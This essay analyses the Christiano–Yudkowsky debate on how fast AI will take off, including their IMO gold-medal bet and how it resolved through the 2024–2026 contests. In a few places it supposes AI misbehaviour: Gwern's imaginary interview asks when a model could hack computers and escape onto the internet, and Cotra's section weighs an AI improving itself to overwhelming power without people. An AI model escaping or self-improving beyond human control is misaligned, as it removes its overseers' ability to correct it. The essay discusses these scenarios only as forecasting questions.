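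Christiano conceded that AlphaGo was a bigger jump than he had first thought. During the live debate he had put it at a few years of progress, but he revised that figure on 21 September. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and by DeepMind's ratings its later system was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he estimated that DeepMind was seven to nine years ahead of schedule, then settled on about ten, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5". Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched for a measure that made the jump look predictable in hindsight. Christiano replied that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He still attributed the jump to how little work people had put into Go.

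In the comments, Christiano wrote that he felt he held the "epistemic high ground" because he was willing to bet on any question Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano publish his view of the next five years and take the credit if it came true. Christiano answered that his predictions all felt boring, so they would prove little without rival forecasts to compare them with. He later retracted his claim to the high ground, writing that it had been "particularly bad" of him to make it if betting wasn't a good use of their time. That claim was about who was arguing more responsibly, and he still expected to make the better forecasts.

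Christiano's proposal for keeping score shows why both men needed to give numbers. He imagined five cases in which Yudkowsky gives something crazy a 20 percent chance of happening and Christiano gives it 5 percent. If the cases are independent, the results would shift the odds between the two forecasters.

| Crazy results out of five | Chance according to Yudkowsky | Chance according to Christiano | Shift in the odds |
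|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 77% | 2.4 to 1 for Christiano |
| 1 | 41% | 20% | 2.0 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 9.6 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

A single surprise is good evidence for Yudkowsky here, but only because someone also counted the four cases without a surprise, which a list of famous surprises leaves out. Yudkowsky accepted this reasoning. He said that if progress is jerky, Christiano should win a little credit in most weeks, and Yudkowsky should win back more once every year or two.

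### EfficientZero

On 3 November, Yudkowsky posted about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. He wrote that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of current AI. The frame counts suggest a 2,000-fold improvement, but MuZero had reached higher scores, and its designers hadn't been trying to learn from so little data.

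Gwern estimated the real gain at about fourfold.

Christiano found a fourfold gain unremarkable because, by his rough guesses, the methods had improved fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why Yudkowsky hadn't dropped his claim after the estimate fell so far. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his own fault, and that fourfold in two years was "standard software improvement speed". DeepMind then published similar results, which made it seem less likely that outsiders had overtaken it. In their transcript, Yudkowsky told Christiano on 26 November, "you win a Bayes point". Both considered the point small because nobody had measured the gain properly.

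Christiano also described what would change his mind. Yudkowsky asked whether his view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research rather than a "weird corner". Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected the research that leads to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. Big applications from clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be truly surprised if the EfficientZero paper proved crucial to making robots work.

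Yudkowsky had come to give large laboratories a bigger role in his scenario. Karnofsky had understood him to expect that a group with a few million dollars a year might overtake companies spending over a billion. Yudkowsky said this was still possible but no longer his leading scenario. He now imagined a big laboratory publishing a technique that looked like a 20 percent improvement but allowed another project to keep learning as it ran, which it previously couldn't do. Progress might be slow at first, while people were driving it, and then build on itself quickly. This scenario is easier to reconcile with heavy investment, but a graph of efficiency would give little warning of it.

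### What a smooth graph can predict

In the comments under the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, Gwern and Matthew Barnett discussed GPT-3 and disagreed about how much a trend line can predict. Barnett's graph showed perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Gwern answered with an imaginary interview. Someone asks a forecaster who uses such graphs how low the score must fall before a model can hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability will appear next, and how much money another small improvement will bring in. The forecaster can't answer any of them and offers to extend the line on the graph.

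Barnett replied that researchers can study how perplexity relates to other measures. He cited a paper on a Google chatbot in which people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity improved. He accepted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might behave differently, but expected them to be uncommon. He also conceded that he couldn't name anyone who had predicted in 2018 that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from a few examples.

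Forecasting an ability from Barnett's graph requires estimating when a model will reach a given perplexity and knowing what a model with that perplexity can do. Barnett's trend line was good enough for the estimate, but Gwern was right that almost nobody could tell in advance what such a model would be able to do. This supports Yudkowsky's view that smooth measures don't show when important abilities will appear. The abilities themselves may still have developed gradually, because an ability can improve for years before anyone thinks to test it.

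### Later changes to the essay's claims

Cotra helped the two men state their disagreement more precisely. She asked how long an AI, working without people, would need to improve itself to overwhelming power. Christiano was sure that an AI able to do this in two hours would come years after one that needed two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that the gap would be years.

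Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs for a given task would halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish about 11 years before the faster one existed. If the gap were only one year, the faster AI would finish first.

Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about where the graph of how long an AI would need to improve itself in this way begins. AI of the time could never do it, however long it ran. She thought Yudkowsky expected the time needed to be short as soon as AI became able to do it, while Christiano expected it to start long and then fall. Christiano said this was probably their most important disagreement. It is also very hard to test, because the graph had no data points. Neither man thought GPT-3 could improve itself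 in this way, and Christiano thought nobody would build a system that could do so only too slowly to be useful.

Cotra also got Yudkowsky to narrow what he inferred from human evolution. Christiano thought humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size and the changes that usually accompany it. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, so humans must have had better-designed brains that gained more from growing. Cotra pointed out that this was evidence of a new design at some time since the dinosaurs, but not necessarily since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that his view didn't require a major redesign that recently, though he still expected many smaller changes. He said intelligence would be less frightening if human evolution had been mostly "more of the same", with predictable returns.

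Christiano conceded a mistake about the history behind his doubling test. In the comments on the November conversation, he said he had chosen a threshold for fast takeoff that would break any plausible historical precedent. A reader replied that AI Impacts had found two precedents in one set of estimates, both around the time of the agricultural revolution, in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. "Yeah, I think this was wrong," Christiano wrote. He suspected that better data would make those accelerations look more gradual, since the estimates rest mostly on guesses about ancient populations. On the available figures, though, the world economy had already grown in the pattern he calls fast, over much longer periods.

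Some readers finished the September log unsure what the two men disagreed about. In a survey that drew 35 responses, one person said their mind hadn't really changed because they couldn't clearly state Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's. In a discussion that MIRI opened on 28 February 2022, Christiano said he thought that he and Yudkowsky differed moderately in how they reasoned about the future and much more in how they communicated. He said that he imagined many possible futures and gave each question a range of probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky had strong views about regularities that should hold in all of them.

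## The predictions and how they turned out

Christiano and Yudkowsky's clearest disagreement about the near future was over the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Contestants write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Roughly the top 8 percent receive gold. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the others required five.

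### Eight percent against sixteen

In November 2021, Christiano said that gold was "significantly more than 5 years away". He put the chance at about 1 percent for 2024 and less than 4 percent by the end of 2025. Within the week, he raised his estimate to 8 percent after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, though no new AI result had come out. He later attributed the change to people's tendency to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are.

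Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16 percent, and that he would have to look into the matter before saying how much more.

Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to reach gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, within the time limits for human contestants. He also forecast a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. To avoid arguments afterward, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, the last one on the second day, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases it would be problem 3.

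Combinatorics is the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and its contest problems often have unusual setups that no standard method fits. Christiano was most confident about problems like these. He thought a gold medal was a noisier test, since two of the six problems are often nearly mechanical and a program can solve most geometry problems by turning them into algebra. An AI would also get four attempts, one per year, and one year's problems might happen to suit it.

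A reader who had helped judge a similar contest thought the two forecasts, 8 and 4 percent, should be much further apart. He pointed to the 2015 IMO, where the five easiest problems were all of kinds that specialized software might handle. He wrote that a program could have scored 35 points that year while being nowhere near solving problem 6, which was combinatorics.

### What the bet was worth

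Christiano proposed to settle the bet in bits of credit rather than money. The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to whatever happened:

- if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit;
- if none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

One bit doubles the odds in favor of the person who earns it. The amounts are so unequal because both men thought gold was unlikely, and Christiano thought it less likely than Yudkowsky did.

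Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, by his own probability, and Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits by his. They had only one such disagreement, and would have needed about twenty independent ones before either could expect to be a full bit ahead.

Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if an AI won, and urged him to state a higher probability in advance. With a higher probability, Yudkowsky would also have lost more credit if he was wrong.

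| Yudkowsky's probability | His gain if an AI wins gold | Christiano's gain if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.0 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 30% | 1.9 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 50% | 2.6 bits | 0.88 bits |

After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as a flat 16 percent.

Christiano originally wrote that someone who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. One reader called that far too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that his version was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, rather than their whole pictures of AI.

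He expected the result to affect his own views more. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. These figures imply that he gave gold about a 13 percent chance if a hard takeoff was coming and about a 6 percent chance otherwise. To be consistent, he would have had to lower his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28 percent if no AI won gold.

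Christiano justified the large update by saying that gold by 2025 would suggest the arrival of new abilities depends on how much engineering effort people happen to make, rather than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". But he also listed limits to what the bet could show. Investment in theorem proving had been low, so the result wouldn't test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. Theorem proving also had little economic importance and almost no earlier trend to extend.

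### One point short in 2024

The first serious attempt came in July 2024, at the third of the four contests, when two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Their combined score was 28 points, the top of the silver range and one point below gold.

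The attempt would have exceeded the bet's time limit in any case. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Humans had also translated the problems into formal language beforehand.

For the second forecast, Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest that year, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. DeepMind's AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3 or the other combinatorics problem. It did solve problem 6, which only five of the 609 human contestants managed.

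The rule did what Christiano wanted it to do, though it may look like a technicality. Epoch AI examined AlphaProof's proof of problem 6 and found a long, tedious case analysis that applied the given property over and over. None of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide resembles it. The two combinatorics problems didn't seem to have a solution of that kind. Contestants could make no progress on them without seeing some deeper structure.

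Some readers suspected that DeepMind had given AlphaProof too much help, because the formal version of problem 6 contained the answer, 2, which contestants have to find themselves. In the discussion under *AI achieves silver medal standard*, another reader quoted Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who had scored the solutions. Gowers explained that the program had generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a short list.

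The 2024 result fell one point short of gold, and it matched Christiano's expectations about *how* an AI might come close. He had thought that a traditional theorem prover might solve the two easy problems, as well as geometry and a few standard types of algebra and number theory. He estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years.

### Gold in July 2025

Before the last eligible contest, Christiano posted detailed criteria on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or a formal one. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems and had to submit a single proof per problem. Nobody could adjust the AI after seeing the problems, or run a hundred attempts and report the best. Partial credit wouldn't count. He would accept a company's own grading as long as it looked defensible.

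Christiano and Yudkowsky had never quite agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have put the probability at about 10 percent if attempts at the 2025 problems were allowed until December. A win on those terms would have earned Yudkowsky about two-thirds of a bit.

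Forecasters were divided. The market had been around 85 percent earlier in the year, but stood at 45 percent at one point after Christiano posted his criteria. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold if Google published a result for it. It gave general-purpose language models a 5 percent chance of solving problem 3 or 6, or of producing a really creative solution.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5, for 35 points. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote in the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

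Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that their model solved five problems within the time limit, working directly from the official problem statements. The IMO's coordinators graded its answers using the same criteria as for students. The IMO confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct, but didn't examine the model or how Google had run it. Google had given the model some general hints about IMO problems and a collection of good solutions to earlier ones.

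The gold cutoff that year was 35 points. Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. So an AI won gold in the last contest that counted, but no AI solved the hardest problem in any of the four years.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results directly with human ones. In a statement that *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reproduces, he imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, lets them work together, or submits only the best of six answers. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could then reliably win gold. Tao's warning matters most for OpenAI's result, since the company set the conditions and chose the graders. Google's official score was enough to settle the bet under Christiano's criteria, so the warning matters less there.

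A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", which earned Yudkowsky the bit at stake in the bet.

### Gold without problem 6

Christiano said in 2022 that he would still raise his probability of a hard takeoff, but by somewhat less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. The 2025 result fits that description, so his probability should have risen from 30 percent, but to less than 50.

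The difficulty ratings of the problems support this caution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run up to 50 for problems he calls "brutal". The five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, so by that measure the models that won gold in 2025 demonstrated less than AlphaProof did when it won silver.

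An IMO usually has two hard problems. If the 2025 contest had included a second one in place of an easier problem, the models would have had to solve it to get five complete solutions. Christiano might have won his bet if the same AI had faced a slightly different set of problems, so he lost partly through the kind of luck he had warned about. The 2025 contest turned out much like the reader's example from 2015.

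Epoch AI regards the gold as incremental progress, because Google had already announced in May 2025 that an earlier version of its model had solved a US national contest problem rated 30. Epoch AI thinks the real achievement in July was reliability. With one submission per problem, the models wrote five proofs that had no logical gaps and that no computer could check automatically.

How the models won also matters for Christiano's reason for updating, which was about a neglected field where a modest engineering effort might suddenly succeed. AlphaProof, a specialized system that only proved theorems, was close to that. The 2025 models, by contrast, were general-purpose language models from companies already spending heavily on reasoning, and Wei credits broad advances in reinforcement learning and in how long a model can think. Progress on a well-funded general technology carried over to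 mathematics, which is more or less how Christiano expects AI to advance.

Yudkowsky could point to other details that resemble his picture of an unpopular idea working inside a system well ahead of the market. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Wei had taken "a research idea few believed in", and both winning models were prototypes that customers couldn't yet use. OpenAI said it wouldn't release anything as good at mathematics for several months. But if the idea was a secret, it gave OpenAI no lead over Google in this contest, since Google reached the same score by a somewhat different method. A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs.

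Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that his early overconfidence and a wish to be consistent had probably kept his final figure too low. He thought it mattered more that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, unusual combinatorics, a view that proved correct in 2025 but wrong a year later.

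### From silver medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), achieved the first perfect AI score at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei's system also scored full marks, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they sent their answers to the organizers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Deedy Das, an American investor, then gave the problems to four other AI systems and reported that all four solved every problem.

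| Contest | Best AI score | Problems solved | Hardest problem by Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | problem 3, unsolved |
| 2025 | 35 | 1 to 5 | problem 6, unsolved |
| 2026 | 42 | all six | solved |

An AI with a perfect score has solved the hardest problem, whichever problem that is, so the event Christiano gave a 4 percent chance happened one contest after the deadline.

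The scores rose by exactly one problem a year. In 2024 the AI was just outside the top tenth of contestants, in 2025 it was in the top tenth, and in 2026 it was level with the top 1 percent. This is the best evidence in mathematics for Christiano's 2021 prediction that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. The steady rise is partly due to chance, though, because the problems varied in difficulty and the time allowed fell from three days in 2024 to a few hours in 2025.

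In his announcement, Wei also compares mathematical tests by how long a top human needs for one question. This is about 0.1 minutes for primary-school arithmetic, 1 minute for a harder set of contest questions, 10 minutes for an American qualifying exam, and 100 minutes for the IMO. AI had mastered the tests in that order. A forum comment titled *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* makes a similar case from the length of software tasks that AI can complete. One reader was suspicious of the phrase "was predictable" because nobody seemed to have made that prediction beforehand. Another doubted that a trend in software could simply be applied to IMO problems.

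Many people who followed the field closely did not expect this result. In 2021 Wei's doctoral adviser had him forecast AI's score in July 2025 on the set of contest questions that take about a minute. Wei predicted 30 percent and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By then, his own model had won gold on much harder problems.

Four months after the perfect scores, AI reached a level that no contest measures. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification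 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In July 2025, the week of the IMO gold medals, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt on whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," Litt answered. He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each IMO problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI might still lack long-term planning, consistency and suitable training data. But he allowed that some or all of these obstacles might disappear soon, so he didn't rule out the proof, which arrived sixteen months later.

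In Wei's series, a working year of 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes, is about three tenfold steps beyond the IMO. Mathematicians had spent far more than a working year trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so AI climbed at least three steps in sixteen months. The comparison is loose, because an AI can work on many parts of a problem at once. Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according to an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even so, the contest scores make progress look slower than it was, because they can't rise above 42. A graph of IMO results would be flat after July 2026 however good the AI became.

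Whether this was slow or quick depends on the starting point and the comparison. AI took 28 months to go from a silver medal to the Riemann hypothesis, and it had passed the ordinary person at mathematics well before that. In 2018 Christiano had half-seriously calculated, from running times and the land speed record, that AI would go from an ordinary person's level to John von Neumann's in less than ten months. By that comparison, AI crossed the human range slowly. But 28 months is very little time for governments, universities or employers to react, and the change would have seemed abrupt to someone who stopped following AI after the silver medal.

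The mathematical record is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. He never said that every ability would jump overnight, and he expected people to find smooth trend lines right up to the decisive break. The record counts against a version of his view in which AI goes from weak to superhuman in each field within days, but it doesn't test the leap he cares most about.

### Coding assistants, chips and research budgets

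The looser predictions from the 2021 discussion lack agreed terms, and neither man scored most of them. Some are still specific enough to check.

Christiano expected coding assistants to bring in less than $10 million a year at first, and then to roughly double their revenue annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. That is about six times what Christiano's rule gives for the whole market in 2025, and Claude Code had several large competitors.

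A market has to more than triple every year to grow from $10 million to $1 billion in four years. Christiano underestimated how fast the market would grow for the product that Yudkowsky had named as the most likely source of a sudden jump in income. Still, the product doesn't seem to have come from nowhere. Programmers had been paying for weaker assistants since 2022, and $1 billion a year is small compared with what the leading companies spent on developing their models, and far less than the sudden $100 billion that Christiano had said he would find crazy. His number was wrong, but growth roughly followed the pattern he described, in which poor products are replaced by better ones that earn more each year.

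He did worse on Nvidia. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expects the company's large markup on AI chips to disappear once the market becomes large enough to attract strong competition. The market grew enormously, and Nvidia's annual reports show revenue rising from $26.9 billion in the year to January 2022 to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025. But its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, also rose, from 65 to 75 percent. This means that its prices went from an average of 2.9 times its direct costs to 4 times.

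These averages include gaming chips and other products, so they understate the markup on AI chips in both years. They still moved in the opposite direction from Christiano's prediction, while the reward for undercutting Nvidia multiplied. Competitors may need more than three years to design a rival chip, find a factory with spare capacity and persuade programmers to switch, but such a delay would support Yudkowsky's argument about TSMC and Intel that competition doesn't always erase a lead. Leads among AI laboratories have lasted only weeks or months, so Christiano's rule about valuable leads seems to work much better for models than for AI chips.

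Christiano also imagined a company like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on capital projects that year. That is close to the amount he imagined, and world economic growth was still about 3 percent at the time. But most of the money pays for data centers that also run search, advertising and services for customers. Alphabet doesn't report how much of it goes toward automating research, so that part of the prediction remains unproven.

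Heavy investment is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he expected people to build AGI on purpose. But it counts against one possibility he wanted to keep open, that the decisive system might come from a part of the field that received little funding. This seems less likely when several companies are spending heavily and looking for new approaches as well as scaling up old ones.

### Ten percent growth before the end

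Christiano's boldest economic prediction was that the world economy would grow by at least 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. That is about three times the 2026 rate, and it is too early to know whether he was right.

The prediction of 10 percent annual growth is a weaker claim than Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. At 10 percent a year, output takes a little over seven years to double. If growth were 7, 10, 15 and 30 percent in successive years and output then doubled in the fifth, the prediction would come true in the second year. But output would have risen by only 76 percent over the first four years, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. Yudkowsky could therefore lose a bet on 10 percent growth and still be right about the kind of takeoff.

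The two men also discussed a bet on rapid growth over several years. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky stressed that the Olympiad question had come up only after he had named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano said he would be happy to bet on fast growth but didn't expect a $10 trillion training run until after people had faced the danger from AI.

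It was hard to find a way for Yudkowsky to collect if he won. Christiano could win the bet in any ordinary year in which growth was high enough, but Yudkowsky would have to wait until money was nearly useless to him. Christiano suggested paying him once the end looked too close for four years of growth to happen first. One sign might be a year of 50 percent growth after a year of less than 10 percent. Christiano admitted that a bet that paid out only "right before the end", on rather arbitrary conditions, was unsatisfying.

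By late 2026 an AI could help prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but world output was growing no faster than before. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects. Christiano has a partial answer, since he had said in advance that proving theorems has little economic importance, and AI coding already brings in substantial revenue. That answer would be weaker if AI reached the same level in engineering, medicine and management and growth still stayed near 3 percent for years.

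### Early is not the same as sudden

One reader returned to the Olympiad bet after the 2025 result and admitted to having lost track of what the disagreement was about. The reader thought people had confused the idea that powerful AI would take a long time to arrive with the idea that progress toward it would be smooth, because Christiano believed both.

When AI reaches a milestone and how gradually it gets there are separate questions. A forecaster might have predicted in 2021 that AI would solve four IMO problems in 2030, five in 2031 and six in 2032. AI solved four in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026, so this forecaster was six years off on every date but right about the pace. A second forecaster, who predicted that AI would solve none until 2026 and then all six at once, was right about the final date but wrong about how AI got there. Both would do equally badly in a bet on whether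 AI wins gold by 2025.

The Olympiad result is therefore good evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Coding revenue is good evidence that he underestimated growth there too, as he largely conceded in his remark about the 90th percentile. Neither result shows a sudden leap without earlier progress. A bet on the largest gain between consecutive contests would have tested his claim that progress is smooth more directly, and the available scores would probably have favored him.

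He can't treat the two claims as entirely separate, though. He said in 2022 that an early gold would raise his probability of both a hard takeoff and an early one, and he later remarked that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. The earlier powerful AI arrives, the less time the economy has to complete a four-year doubling first.
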